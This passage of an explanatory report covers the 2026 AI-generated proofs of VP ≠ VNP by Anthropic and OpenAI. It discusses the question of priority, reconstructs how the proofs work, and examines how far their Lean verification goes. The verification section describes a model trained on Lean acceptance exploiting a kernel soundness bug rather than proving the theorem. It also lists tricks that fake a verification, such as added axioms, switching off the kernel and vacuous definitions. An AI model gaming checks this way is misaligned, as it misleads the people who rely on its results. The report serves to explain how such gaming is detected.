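Such a rumour would have contained very little mathematics. Most experts already expected VP and VNP to differ, so the only news would have been that a current model could prove it. This could still matter to a company deciding whether to use more computing power on a problem its model had not yet solved. If OpenAI's date is right, a rumour from Anthropic would have had to reach OpenAI before 6 November to affect its discovery. A rumour from OpenAI would have had more time to influence Anthropic, which published 17 days after that date.

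Published results could have supplied mathematics for a proof, and the OpenAI manuscript in Anthropic's reference list may be an example. 新智元 says it is among the most recent references but does not give its title. Other accounts give neither its title nor its role in Anthropic's proof.

The reference could be to OpenAI's summer collection, which Anthropic would probably have cited only as background to its much larger bound. It could also be to OpenAI's October results on determinants and restricted circuits, from which Anthropic's model could more plausibly have borrowed a lemma or a technique. It could even be to OpenAI's own proof of VP ≠ VNP, since 新智元's article appeared a day after that proof, which left Anthropic time to add a reference.

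A reference in a historical introduction would not affect whether the proofs were independent. If Anthropic's proof uses an OpenAI lemma, the two proofs are still separate discoveries, but Anthropic's model built on OpenAI's published work, as mathematicians routinely do with each other's work. The reference also limits how early Anthropic could have finished its paper, but not how early it found the proof, since authors often add references at the end.

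A model can also learn an idea without anyone citing its source. According to Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock*, OpenAI published walkthroughs of its model's reasoning with the summer results. Rivals could study the model's approach as well as the finished proofs. If Anthropic's training data included these walkthroughs, its model could have learned a technique from them. There is no evidence that this happened, but it would be hard to detect.

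The Navier–Stokes dispute shows how hard it is to rule out this kind of influence. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied that the company had used Buckmaster and Alpöge's prompts or proofs to prompt its models, and OpenAI said it had not looked at their user data. But the company could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models, although it thought this unlikely. These statements are compatible because material can influence a model through training without appearing in a prompt. In its report on the dispute, Scientific American (2026) describes where AI's mathematical ideas come from as notoriously hard to trace.

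### A finished proof waiting for release

The proofs were published 3 hours and 47 minutes apart, and it is more likely that one company reacted to the other than that the timing was a coincidence. The companies could choose when to publish a proof, but not when their models would find one. If each company had published at a random moment in the same 30 days, the chance of a gap this short would have been about 1 per cent. If they had published at random moments within ten working hours on each of 20 working days, the chance would have been about 4 per cent.

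The simplest explanation is that OpenAI had a proof ready, or nearly ready, and published it when Anthropic's appeared. The 440,000 lines of Lean and the claim about 6 November both fit this. In its README, OpenAI left the question of who was first entirely to the mathematical community. It would have had little reason to write this unless it knew of a rival proof, although it may have added the remark after the release. The October announcements followed the same pattern, except that Anthropic was second and must have had a proof ready.

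OpenAI's other papers complicate this explanation. miho reports that OpenAI published nine more mathematical papers on 24 November, including one that determines how fast matrix multiplication can be and another that gives a faster Fourier transform. OpenAI was evidently preparing a large release that week, and the VP ≠ VNP paper may have been part of it. If so, Anthropic's release brought that paper forward by a day at most. Anthropic may also have heard about OpenAI's plans and hurried to publish first.

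The gaps in the checking of both proofs are weak evidence that either company was in a hurry in November, because the October releases had similar gaps. OpenAI's Lean proof in October covered a slightly slower algorithm than the one in its paper, and Anthropic wrote that no person was known to have checked its formal statement. The gaps therefore seem to reflect how the companies usually publish.

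OpenAI could have been rewriting the paper and completing the Lean proof until shortly before the release, so the 17-day delay does not show that it was deliberately holding the proof back.

Most likely, the models found their proofs separately and one company's release prompted the other's. The main evidence for separate discovery is that the proofs differ at key steps and that OpenAI had so much finished work to publish within hours. Neither point depends on the unverified date of 6 November. Anthropic's model could still have learned something from OpenAI's earlier papers.

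### Priority

Mathematicians usually date a result from when it became public, and they often share the credit when two groups find it independently at about the same time. Anthropic published first on VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI published first on the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. To show that its model proved VP ≠ VNP first, OpenAI would have to produce a dated record that outsiders can verify, such as a log of the run or a manuscript that someone outside the company received at the time. Anthropic would have to do the same, because even a verified date of 6 November for OpenAI's proof would not make it first if Claude had found its proof in October.

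## How the two proofs work and what they took from earlier mathematics

Both papers prove a lower bound for the permanent, and VP ≠ VNP follows because the permanent is in VNP. Anthropic's theorem is that every arithmetic circuit for the permanent of an $n \times n$ matrix has size at least

$$2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})},$$

and OpenAI's theorem has the exponent 5/4 in place of 4/3. The symbol Ω stands for an unspecified constant factor. Written out, Anthropic's bound is $2^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$ for some fixed number $c > 0$ and all large $n$.

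Most of what outsiders know about the arguments comes from two blog posts of 24 November. According to Fortnow's outline on the blog Computational Complexity, Anthropic's proof uses a variant of Strassen's asymptotic spectrum, a theory from the 1980s, to split the problem into two cases. A rank argument settles one and diagonalization settles the other. Aaronson describes both companies' proofs as a kind of "compression" followed by diagonalization. The posts name the main tools but not the lemmas that connect them. But the tools are standard, and the way they normally work shows what the new proofs had to add.

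### The size of the bounds

Since $2^{(\log n)^{4/3}}$ equals $n^{(\log n)^{1/3}}$, Anthropic's bound is a power of $n$ whose exponent grows slowly. The exponent in OpenAI's bound is $(\log n)^{1/4}$, which grows even more slowly. The table uses base-2 logarithms and sets the unknown constants to 1.

| Rows in the matrix | Anthropic's bound | OpenAI's bound |
|---|---|---|
| $2^{10}$ (1,024) | $n^{2.2}$ | $n^{1.8}$ |
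| $2^{16}$ (65,536) | $n^{2.5}$ | $n^{2}$ |
| $2^{81}$ | $n^{4.3}$ | $n^{3}$ |
| $2^{1000}$ | $n^{10}$ | $n^{5.6}$ |
| $2^{10000}$ | $n^{21.5}$ | $n^{10}$ |

With these constants, OpenAI's bound exceeds the immediate bound of about $n^2$ only when the matrix has more than 65,536 rows. With the real constants, that threshold could be much larger. If $c$ were 1/100, Anthropic's bound would exceed $n^2$ only beyond $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ rows. VP ≠ VNP still follows, because the exponent eventually exceeds every fixed number whatever the constant is. But the theorems give no useful information about any matrix that someone would store on a computer.

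The lower bounds are also far below the number of operations the best known method uses. For $n = 2^{1000}$, Anthropic's formula gives a lower bound of $2^{10000}$ operations, while Ryser's formula takes about $2^n$, where $n$ itself has 302 digits. The number actually required could be anywhere between the two.

For exact circuits over the same field, Anthropic's theorem implies OpenAI's because its bound is larger for all large $n$. It also gives a lower bound on how large a matrix must be for its determinant to equal the permanent, which is an older question. An $m \times m$ determinant has circuits of size about $m^4$, so $m$ must be at least roughly the fourth root of the circuit bound. Taking the fourth root only divides the constant $c$ in the exponent by four, so Aaronson gives the same expression, $\exp(\Omega(\log^{4/3} n))$, for $m$, whereas OpenAI's bound from October was only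 cubic.

### Rank arguments

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that can be chosen so that none is a linear combination of the others. In a rank argument, one turns polynomials into matrices and shows that each easily computed building block has a matrix of low rank. A polynomial whose matrix has high rank therefore needs many blocks.

Take $f = x_1y_1 + x_2y_2$, and suppose that each building block is a product of a sum in the $x$ variables and a sum in the $y$ variables. Write the coefficients in a table with a row for each $x$ and a column for each $y$. For a single product $(\alpha x_1 + \beta x_2)(\gamma y_1 + \delta y_2)$ and for $f$ the tables are

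$$\begin{pmatrix} \alpha\gamma & \alpha\delta \\ \beta\gamma & \beta\delta \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In the first table the rows are multiples of each other, so its rank is at most 1. The second table has rank 2. The rank of a sum of tables is at most the sum of their ranks, so $f$ needs at least two products. In the same way, $x_1y_1 + \dots + x_ny_n$ needs $n$ products, whatever the constants are.

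The same method gives a large number for the permanent. Here we split the matrix into its top and bottom halves and take each building block to be a product of a polynomial in the top entries and a polynomial in the bottom entries. The table then has rank $\binom{n}{n/2}$, the number of ways to choose which half of the columns the top rows use. The rank is 6 for a 4×4 matrix and 184,756 for a 20×20 matrix.

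But the determinant's table has exactly the same rank as the permanent's. In the 2×2 case, for example, the tables for $ad + bc$ and $ad - bc$ both have rank 2. Yet the determinant has circuits of size about $n^4$. The rank argument doesn't apply to those circuits because they mix entries from the top and bottom halves, which the building blocks may not do. High rank therefore proves a lower bound only for computations of a restricted form. In 1991, Noam Nisan used the rank argument for formulas in which the order of multiplication matters, and proved exponential lower bounds for both the determinant and the permanent.

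People had a plan for extending lower bounds on such restricted forms to general circuits. Any small circuit for a polynomial of degree $d$ can be flattened into four layers, but this increases its size to about $n^{\sqrt d}$. A four-layer lower bound that grows faster than this, for some polynomial in VNP, would therefore prove VP ≠ VNP. *Raise the constant-depth arithmetic exponent* (2026), an entry in an online list of open problems, gives the record as of August for circuits with $\Delta$ layers of multiplication as $n^{\Omega(d^{1/\varphi^{2\Delta}})}$, where $\varphi$ is the golden ratio, about 1.618. A four-layer circuit has two layers of multiplication, so the record there was roughly $n^{d^{0.15}}$, while the plan required more than $n^{d^{0.5}}$. Neither Fortnow nor Aaronson mentions flattening. If Anthropic's proof doesn't use it, there must be another reason why a rank argument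 applies to a general circuit, and the split into cases is the most likely place to find it.

### Strassen's asymptotic spectrum

Strassen developed the asymptotic spectrum to study how much computation is needed to do the same task many times. Doing $k$ copies together can take much less computation than doing them one by one.

A small example is the polynomial $x^2y$, which takes three cubes to write exactly but only two to approximate. Take $k$ copies in separate variables and multiply them together. Expanding three cubes for each copy gives $3^k$ terms. Alternatively, one can multiply the two-cube expressions:

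$$\prod_{i=1}^{k}\left[(x_i + \varepsilon y_i)^3 - x_i^3\right] = 3^k\varepsilon^k \prod_{i=1}^{k} x_i^2y_i + \text{higher powers of } \varepsilon.$$

The left side has $2^k$ terms and is a polynomial in $\varepsilon$ of degree at most $3k$. Evaluating it at $3k+1$ different values of $\varepsilon$ is enough to isolate the coefficient of $\varepsilon^k$ exactly, even though the method started from an approximation. This takes at most $(3k+1)2^k$ terms, which for 20 copies is about 64 million instead of 3.5 billion. As $k$ grows, the average factor by which each copy multiplies the number of terms falls from 3 towards 2.

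The general theory has objects that one can add and multiply, and an order in which $a \le b$ means that some simple operation turns $b$ into $a$. For matrices, $A \le B$ can mean that $A = UBV$ for some matrices $U$ and $V$. In the asymptotic version, $a \lesssim b$ means that one can obtain $a^k$ from $2^{o(k)}$ copies of $b^k$, where $2^{o(k)}$ grows more slowly than any exponential in $k$. The factor $3k+1$ in the example grows this slowly, so it does not affect the asymptotic order.

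The asymptotic spectrum is the set of all functions $\phi$ that give each object a non-negative number and satisfy

$$\phi(a+b) = \phi(a) + \phi(b), \quad \phi(ab) = \phi(a)\phi(b), \quad \phi(1) = 1, \quad a \le b \Rightarrow \phi(a) \le \phi(b).$$

For matrices the only such function is the rank. Strassen was interested in tensors, which are tables of numbers with three or more directions instead of two. For them there are many functions, and nobody has a complete list. Strassen proved that, under mild conditions on the order,

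$$a \lesssim b \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \phi(a) \le \phi(b) \text{ for every } \phi \text{ in the spectrum}.$$

One direction is easy, since every $\phi$ respects the order. The surprising direction is that if no function of this kind rules out a bulk conversion of $b$ into $a$ with little overhead, then such a conversion exists, although the theorem doesn't construct it.

Strassen first used the spectrum to study matrix multiplication. Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes about $n^\omega$ operations, and $2^\omega$ is the largest value that any function in the spectrum gives to the tensor for 2×2 multiplication. The ordinary ranks all give 4, which proves only that $\omega \ge 2$. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that $\omega$ is exactly 9/4, so some function in the spectrum gives this tensor the value $2^{9/4}$, or about 4.76. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY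 SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had not expected this result to be much easier than P ≠ NP.

By 2025 the theory had become fairly easy to apply to new kinds of objects. Wigderson and Zuiddam (2025) wrote a self-contained survey of its old and new applications, splitting the proofs into modules and making each as general as they could. Zuiddam had already extended the theory from tensors to graphs, where it describes how much information one can send through a noisy channel without error. Anyone who wants to apply it to a new kind of object has to define a sum, a product and an order, then check that they meet the theorem's conditions. Anthropic's "variant" presumably does something like this for objects related to circuits. Fortnow does not specify the objects or how the variant differs from Strassen's theory.

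### Diagonalization and the need for compression

Diagonalization goes back to Georg Cantor's 1891 proof that no list can contain every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. Given any list, Cantor built a new sequence whose first digit differs from the first digit of the first sequence, whose second digit differs from the second digit of the second, and so on, so that it differs from every sequence on the list. Complexity theorists use the same idea to show that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. Fortnow surveyed such uses in 2000.

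Arithmetic circuits pose an extra difficulty because they can contain any constants. Over the complex numbers there are too many circuits to put in a list. The usual solution is to treat all circuits of the same shape together. For example, consider all polynomials of the form

$$(ax + b)^2 = a^2x^2 + 2abx + b^2.$$

The three coefficients $c_2$, $c_1$ and $c_0$ satisfy $c_1^2 = 4c_0c_2$ for every choice of $a$ and $b$, so any quadratic whose coefficients violate this equation lies outside the family. One example is $x^2 + 1$, for which the left side is 0 and the right side is 4. This example fails in characteristic 2, where $4 = 0$ and $x^2 + 1 = (x+1)^2$.

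The same argument works for circuits of any size. A circuit with $s$ operations contains at most $2s$ constants, since each operation has two inputs. If a polynomial has $N$ freely chosen coefficients and $N$ is greater than $2s$, then for each circuit shape there is an equation that the coefficients of every polynomial computed by that shape satisfy, but most choices of coefficients violate. There are finitely many shapes, so their equations can be multiplied together into one. Over an infinite field, some choice of coefficients violates this combined equation, which gives a polynomial with $N$ terms that needs at least about $N/2$ operations.

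On its own, this result is useless for the permanent. Valiant's method turns the new polynomial into a permanent by first writing it as a formula with about $Nd$ operations, where $d$ is its degree, and the resulting matrix has about $6Nd$ rows. This gives a lower bound of about $m/(12d)$ operations for the permanent of a matrix with $m = 6Nd$ rows, which is much weaker than the immediate bound of $m^2$.

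A useful diagonalization has to produce a polynomial that needs $s$ operations but fits into a permanent with $m$ rows, where $s$ grows faster than every fixed power of $m$. Its coefficients can't be chosen freely, because a matrix with $m$ rows has room for only $m^2$ independent constants. They have to follow a short rule that a sum of the kind used to define VNP can compute. Finding suitable coefficients by trying all possibilities would normally take far too long.

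One way around this is to argue by contradiction. If the permanent had small circuits, so would every exponentially large sum in VNP, and so would sums nested inside other sums. Those circuits might make it possible to find the coefficients of the hard polynomial and compute it with few operations, which would contradict the way it was built. Replacing each sum with a circuit makes the overall circuit somewhat larger, which could explain why both bounds fall so far short of exponential.

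Arguments of this shape already existed for Boolean circuits. In 2010 Ryan Williams proved that small Boolean circuits of a certain shallow type cannot solve every problem in NEXP, the exponential-time version of NP. Williams showed that if they could, a slightly faster method for analysing the circuits would speed up every computation in NEXP, which a classical diagonalization rules out. Aaronson describes the 2026 proofs as a difficult compression followed by a diagonalization, which suggests a similar argument for arithmetic circuits. But Aaronson doesn't specify what is compressed, and the proofs may work quite differently.

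### How Anthropic's two cases fit together

For two objects $a$ and $b$ in Strassen's theorem, either $\phi(a) > \phi(b)$ for some function $\phi$, or no such function exists. These two outcomes correspond well to the two cases in Fortnow's outline.

If such a $\phi$ exists, it shows that one cannot obtain $a$ cheaply from $b$. The functions in the spectrum behave like ranks, and for matrices the rank is the only one, so a lower bound proved with such a function would be a rank argument. If no such $\phi$ exists, Strassen's theorem guarantees a cheap way to turn many copies of $b$ into many copies of $a$. This is a form of compression, as with the 20 copies of $x^2y$, and it could provide what the diagonalization needs. The proof would then go as follows:

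1. Assume that the permanent has circuits smaller than the bound, and use them to define the objects to compare.
2. If a rank-like function separates the objects, use it to show directly that the assumed circuits are too small.
3. If no function separates them, use the resulting conversion to compress a computation.
4. Use the compressed computation to build a polynomial that both has and cannot have a small circuit.

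This is a reconstruction from Fortnow's outline and the standard theory, and the details in Anthropic's paper could well differ. It explains why a rank argument could succeed here when it fails for circuits in general. The determinant's high rank shows that rank alone is not enough, but the rank argument here needs to work only in a case where the spectrum already gives extra information, and the diagonalization only where compression is possible.

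The overall bound is the weaker of the bounds from the two cases, which may explain the exponent 4/3. To illustrate with made-up formulas, write $L$ for $\log n$ and suppose that the border between the cases depends on a number $t$ that one can choose. If one case gave $2^{tL}$ and the other $2^{L^2/t^2}$, the best choice would be $t = L^{1/3}$, and both cases would give $2^{L^{4/3}}$. If the second case gave only $2^{L^2/t^3}$, the best choice would be $t = L^{1/4}$, and both would give OpenAI's $2^{L^{5/4}}$. Fractional exponents often come from such a compromise and usually reflect the method more than the problem, so a better treatment of either case could improve the bound.

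### OpenAI's proof and how similar it is

Much less is known about OpenAI's 30-page argument. Aaronson gives its bound and says it has the same two stages, compression and diagonalization. No commentator mentions it using an asymptotic spectrum, a split into cases or a rank argument. The proof may not use those tools, or the commentators may have concentrated on Anthropic's proof because it came first. Fortnow's post discusses only Anthropic's paper.

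The press reports stress the differences between the two proofs, 新智元 more than 张, whereas Aaronson thinks the techniques "look similar". Aaronson is the only complexity theorist of the three, but he wrote within a day of the release and qualified the comparison with "From what little I understand so far". The statements are less contradictory than they sound, because two proofs can both compress something and then diagonalize while using different objects, lemmas and ways of compressing.

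The different bounds are evidence that the two proofs really differ. When both companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October, their algorithms had the same running time. Here the exponents are 4/3 and 5/4, so either at least one step of OpenAI's argument loses more than the corresponding step of Anthropic's, or the steps don't correspond at all. The first would be a modest difference, since two people following the same plan can easily estimate a quantity with different care. The papers' lengths are weaker evidence. Anthropic's paper is more than twice as long, but it proves a stronger bound and, going by its title, covers every field, and both could take many pages.

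The two proofs appear to share a plan and differ in how they carry it out. Saying more would require matching the two papers' lemmas one by one, and in particular checking whether OpenAI's compression step is Strassen's theorem in another form. If it is, both proofs would use the asymptotic spectrum, though only one of the papers names it.

### Fields and border circuits

Aaronson gives the bounds for the permanent over all fields of characteristic other than 2. Anthropic's title, "VP ≠ VNP over every field", also includes characteristic 2, so the paper must use another polynomial there. The Hamiltonian cycle polynomial is an obvious candidate, but the commentary doesn't name the one Anthropic used. No account mentions a separate argument for characteristic 2 in OpenAI's paper. If there is none, that paper proves the conjecture for the real and complex numbers and most other fields, and only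 Anthropic's covers characteristic 2.

The published accounts don't give the size of OpenAI's lower bound for border circuits, and they mention no border bound for Anthropic's paper.

Some arguments extend to border circuits automatically. In the rank example, the table for $f = x_1y_1 + x_2y_2$ has determinant 1. Any table close enough to it has a nonzero determinant, and so also has rank 2. Single products therefore cannot even approximate $f$. The same reasoning applies when a polynomial is shown to lie outside a family because it violates an equation that every member satisfies. Every polynomial $(ax+b)^2$ satisfies $c_1^2 - 4c_0c_2 = 0$, and so does every limit of such polynomials. For $x^2 + 1$ the left side is −4, so it is not such a limit.

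An argument by contradiction is harder to extend. It now starts from the weaker assumption that the permanent has small border circuits, and every later step has to tolerate the approximation error. When the argument inserts one such circuit into another, for example, it has to keep the inner error from becoming large in the output. OpenAI evidently found a way to control this error, at least for its own compression.

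If OpenAI's border bound is superpolynomial over the complex numbers, it also proves the conjecture of Mulmuley and Sohoni, the first target of geometric complexity theory. Every limit of polynomials obtained from determinants of polynomial size has a border circuit of polynomial size, so a superpolynomial border bound means the permanent cannot be such a limit. The conjecture would then have been proved without any of the programme's methods. Fortnow notes that Anthropic's proof contains essentially no algebraic geometry, and "could not say" what this means for the programme.

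### The natural proofs barrier

Complexity theorists had reasons to think that lower bounds of this kind would be difficult. The best known is the natural proofs barrier, which Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich described in 1994. They noticed that most lower bounds for Boolean circuits worked by finding a property with three features:

- No function with small circuits has the property.
- A reasonable share of all functions have it.
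- One can test quickly, from a function's full table of values, whether the function has it.

Cryptographers believe that small circuits can compute functions that no efficient test can tell apart from random ones. A property of this kind would provide such a test, since many random functions have the property and functions with small circuits do not. So if the cryptographers are right, no such property can prove strong lower bounds for general Boolean circuits.

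For arithmetic circuits, the counterpart of the property is an equation in the coefficients of a polynomial. For example, the expression $c_1^2 - 4c_0c_2$ is zero for every polynomial $(ax+b)^2$, nonzero for almost all other quadratics, and easy to compute. Rank arguments produce equations of the same type, because certain determinants of a low-rank table are zero and determinants are easy to compute. An algebraic natural proof of VP ≠ VNP would consist of an easily computed equation that holds for every polynomial in VP and fails for some polynomial in VNP.

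It was less clear whether such equations exist for VP than in the Boolean case, because the cryptographic assumption has no well-established algebraic version. Kumar, Ramya and colleagues proved in *If VNP is hard, then so are equations for it* (2020) that if the permanent needs circuits of exponential size, then no efficiently computable equation holds for everything in VNP. Earlier that year, they and Prerona Chatterjee had shown that efficiently computable equations exist for the polynomials that have only small whole-number coefficients, as the permanent has. The evidence for an algebraic barrier was therefore mixed. The 2026 bounds don't settle the question, because they are much smaller than the exponential bound that Kumar and colleagues assume.

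Aaronson thinks diagonalization should avoid the barrier because it doesn't produce a test for hardness. A natural proof gives a test for whether any given polynomial is hard, whereas a diagonal argument builds one particular hard polynomial and may leave no quick way to tell whether another one is hard. The rank half of Anthropic's proof may well look natural, but it covers only one of the cases, so it doesn't have to provide a test that works against all of VP.

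Diagonalization has its own barrier. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay considered computers with a device, called an oracle, that answers certain questions in a single step. They found one oracle with which P equals NP and another with which P and NP differ. A typical diagonal argument remains valid when every computer gets the same oracle, so it cannot settle P versus NP by itself.

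Aaronson suspects that there is an explanation of how the new proofs evade an algebraic version of this barrier, but he can't yet give it. A commenter on the same post asked whether an algebraic version exists. It would presumably concern circuits with an extra gate that computes some difficult polynomial in one step. If some such gate made VP and VNP equal, a correct proof of VP ≠ VNP would have to fail for circuits with that gate, so it would have to use some special fact about addition and multiplication. The step where Anthropic's argument fails for those circuits would show which of its ingredients is essential.

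### Older ideas and new ones

Every tool in Fortnow's outline existed before 2000. The completeness of the permanent dates from 1979, the asymptotic spectrum dates from the 1980s, and rank arguments and diagonalization are older. The variant of the spectrum that applies to circuits seems to be new, as do the compression step, which Aaronson calls "highly nontrivial", and the way the parts fit together.

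Researchers had also connected diagonalization with this conjecture. *Iterated Lower Bound Formulas* (Santhanam and Tzameret, 2024) studies IPS, a system in which a proof that some equations have no solution takes the form of an arithmetic circuit. The paper constructs a sequence of logical formulas that have no polynomial-size IPS proofs if and only if VP ≠ VNP, so the 2026 theorem implies that they have no such proofs. Each formula is a statement that certain other formulas about VP and VNP have no short proofs, and the argument that links them is a diagonalization. No account lists this work among the sources of either company's proof, so it may have had no influence, but the idea of diagonalizing against arithmetic circuits was available in the literature that such models learn from.

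From this outline, the proofs look like a new combination of known methods. But an outline can mislead because it describes a proof in terms readers already know, and a lemma with no precedent is harder to fit into a sentence than a rank argument. Seventy pages can contain much new mathematics that a summary this short would miss.

The finished proofs also don't show how the models arrived at the combination. Anthropic's model could have started with the asymptotic spectrum, noticed that Strassen's theorem gives two cases, and looked for a way to handle each. Or it could have tried diagonalization first, found that it failed whenever some rank-like quantity was large, and then used that quantity to finish the proof. Both routes could have led to the same paper. If someone at Anthropic had suggested trying Strassen's asymptotic spectrum, which would have been a major contribution, the proof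 would not show it.

Finding Anthropic's argument required knowledge of both tensor theory and structural complexity theory, where diagonalization is a standard tool, and the ability to apply a general theorem to objects it was not designed for. Few people work in both fields, but a language model trains on the literature of both. The two companies' models apparently followed the same plan, which suggests that the plan was within reach of a system with this background rather than the product of one very lucky run. This inference is weaker if Anthropic's model took part of the plan from the OpenAI manuscript that Anthropic's paper cites.

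## What the machine checks established

Hardly anyone outside the two companies has worked through either argument in detail, so most of the confidence in the proofs comes from Lean. There is good evidence that each step follows from the ones before, but much less that each Lean proof's final theorem correctly states Valiant's conjecture.

### What each Lean proof covers

OpenAI's Lean proof has about 440,000 lines, six times as many as Anthropic's 73,000, although its paper is less than half as long. That is about 1,000 lines of Lean per page of Anthropic's paper and nearly 15,000 per page of OpenAI's. These figures are weak evidence of how thorough either proof is, because code written by a model can contain unused lemmas, several versions of the same argument, or background theory missing from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. No account breaks down the lines by purpose.

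OpenAI's code leaves out the paper's bound for border circuits, as 新智元 reports. The omission doesn't affect Valiant's conjecture, which concerns exact circuits, but it matters for Mulmuley and Sohoni's conjecture.

Anthropic's paper contains more than the blog posts of 24 November mention. According to Antipov (2026), in *VP ≠ VNP. Искусственный интеллект Claude претендует на решение 47-летней математической загадки* on the Russian site SecurityLab, the paper proves the bound for the permanent over every field of characteristic other than 2 and for the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial over every field. The second result extends the theorem to characteristic 2. Antipov and Faisal both report that the bounds also hold for border circuits, so Anthropic too has a border bound. Neither lists the theorems in the Lean code. If the code covers only the permanent, the result in characteristic 2 rests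 on the paper alone.

### From compiling to independent kernels

The simplest check is to compile the code. Lean expands each proof into full detail and normally passes it to the kernel, and the code compiles if Lean reports no errors. But a Lean file is also a program. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that authors can rewrite much of the process that turns source code into proofs, and that a file can run arbitrary commands while it compiles. Successful compilation is therefore weak evidence when nobody has read the code.

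Next, one short command lists the axioms a theorem depends on. Most mathematics in Lean uses the same three axioms. One makes equivalent statements equal, one allows a choice from any nonempty collection, and one makes related objects equal when Lean groups them together. Any other axiom needs an explanation.

The same list shows whether a theorem relies on a missing proof. An author can write `sorry` in place of a proof, and every theorem that relies on it then depends on an axiom called `sorryAx`. Checking the list works better than searching the text for `sorry`, because a search would flag harmless uses in unused lemmas and could miss one that matters if custom notation hid it.

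Next, a program called leanchecker replays the stored proofs through the kernel without running the source code that produced them. Finally, one can check the proofs with a kernel that other people wrote from scratch, such as nanoda, which is written in the programming language Rust.

In *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, the pseudonymous author Sonny tried these checks on seven tiny files. Six each contained a trick, usually to "prove" that 2 + 2 = 5, and one contained none. All seven compiled. The table shows which checks exposed four of the tricks.

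| Trick | List of axioms | Replay with leanchecker | nanoda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add "2 + 2 = 5" as an axiom | Shows it | Accepts | Refuses the axiom |
| Leave a placeholder | Shows it | Accepts | Refuses the axiom |
| Switch off the kernel while compiling | Shows nothing | Rejects | Fails |
| Define "prime" so that 1 is prime | Shows nothing unusual | Accepts | Accepts |

Leanchecker accepts the first two files because adding an axiom is legal in Lean. Only a person or model that reads the definition can catch the last trick.

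A second kernel also protects against mistakes in the first. A soundness bug is a flaw that lets a kernel accept a proof of something false, and Lean can then derive any theorem from that false statement. Lean's kernel had such a bug in 2026, and Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, published a postmortem on 1 August. The danger is greater with AI-written code because developers often train models by rewarding proofs that Lean accepts, and such a model could learn to exploit a bug instead of finding a proof. It would have to find a flaw in each of two independent kernels to get a false theorem past both.

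### Which checks the two proofs have passed

Antipov says the second checker Anthropic runs on its proof is nanoda. miho reports that the proof passed an external check by three independently implemented systems, but doesn't name the systems or the people who ran them. This claim has less support than the nanoda result. The number may be right, since anyone can download the code and run more kernels on it, or it may come from a mix-up with Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which three independent kernels had accepted a few days earlier.

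No account lists the axioms used in either proof or mentions a replay with leanchecker. A user can configure nanoda to reject all but the three standard axioms, as Sonny did. If Anthropic used that setting, the nanoda result also rules out extra axioms and placeholders. For OpenAI's proof, the accounts report only that Lean accepted the part about exact circuits, and they mention no second kernel.

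Filling these gaps would take little computing time. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) gives the length of the Riemann proof as 17.4 million lines, and nanoda checked it in 28 minutes with 80 parallel threads. If the time grows in proportion to the number of lines, Anthropic's VP ≠ VNP proof would take about ten minutes on a single thread and OpenAI's about an hour. Someone may well have done this without publishing the result.

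### A fuller set of checks

The Riemann proof has a more complete record of its checks. Andrew Sutherland (2026) published the results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a page at MIT, on 20 November, the day of the announcement. He ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Claude had also helped to write the proof, but this matters little for the kernels' results because Sutherland published the logs and files others need to repeat the runs.

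All 175,187 modules, the separate files that make up the proof, compiled without errors. The five main theorems depended only on the three standard axioms, and leanchecker replayed every module without a rejection. Three independently written kernels, nanoda, con-leche and lean4lean, also accepted the proof. Five modules initially exceeded lean4lean's step limit but passed once Sutherland raised it. Older versions of con-leche and a related program returned no verdict because they didn't support one kind of definition in the proof. Sutherland recorded these problems so readers can tell whether a checker found an error or could not finish.

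Sutherland also checked the statement of the main theorem. It uses the definition of the Riemann hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, which human experts review. That review wouldn't cover changes to the local copy of Mathlib, so Sutherland confirmed that its 8,322 compiled files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

A tool called Comparator is designed for this last stage. It takes a "challenge" file with the statements but no proofs, and a "solution" file with the proofs. According to Reservoir, the online index of Lean packages, a successful run guarantees that the solution proves the same statements as the challenge, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel. People then need to read only the challenge and the definitions it uses. When Sutherland last updated the page, Comparator's full run and a slow run of Lean's own kernel on the exported proof were still in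 progress. An independent version of the comparison had already confirmed all five theorems. By 30 November, six checkers had accepted the proof, according to Novaknown.

OpenAI uses Comparator for at least some of its results, since its October files include a folder of challenges. No account mentions a challenge for VP ≠ VNP from either company. The accounts also don't mention any human-written definitions of VP and VNP in Lean that the companies could have used, as the Riemann proof used Mathlib's. If the models wrote these definitions, a reader has to check them as well as the final theorem.

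### How a wrong definition passes every kernel

Suppose a model writes the following definition of an arithmetic circuit whose inputs are the entries of an $n \times n$ matrix. The symbol ℚ stands for the rational numbers.

```
inductive Circuit (n : ℕ)
  | entry : Fin n → Fin n → Circuit n
  | const : ℚ → Circuit n
  | add   : Circuit n → Circuit n → Circuit n
  | mul   : ℚ → Circuit n → Circuit n
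```

These lines define a circuit as a matrix entry, a constant, or a sum or product of two circuits. The model then states the theorem: for every exponent $c$ and all large $n$, every circuit computing the $n \times n$ permanent has more than $n^c$ operations.

The last line of the definition mistakenly allows a circuit to be multiplied by a number but not by another circuit. Every such circuit computes a polynomial of degree at most 1, but the permanent has degree $n$. For $n \ge 2$, no such circuit computes the permanent, so the theorem is vacuously true. The proof is short, uses standard axioms, and is valid, so every kernel should accept it.

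Replacing ℚ in the last line with `Circuit n` corrects the obvious error, but a subtler one remains. The definition builds each circuit as a tree, in which every intermediate result can be used only once, so it describes formulas rather than general circuits.

A lower bound of $2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$ on the formula size of the permanent would be a major result, but it would not prove VP ≠ VNP. Any circuit of polynomial size and degree can be rewritten as a formula of size $2^{O((\log n)^2)}$, which is far above that bound, so the permanent could satisfy the bound and still have polynomial-size circuits.

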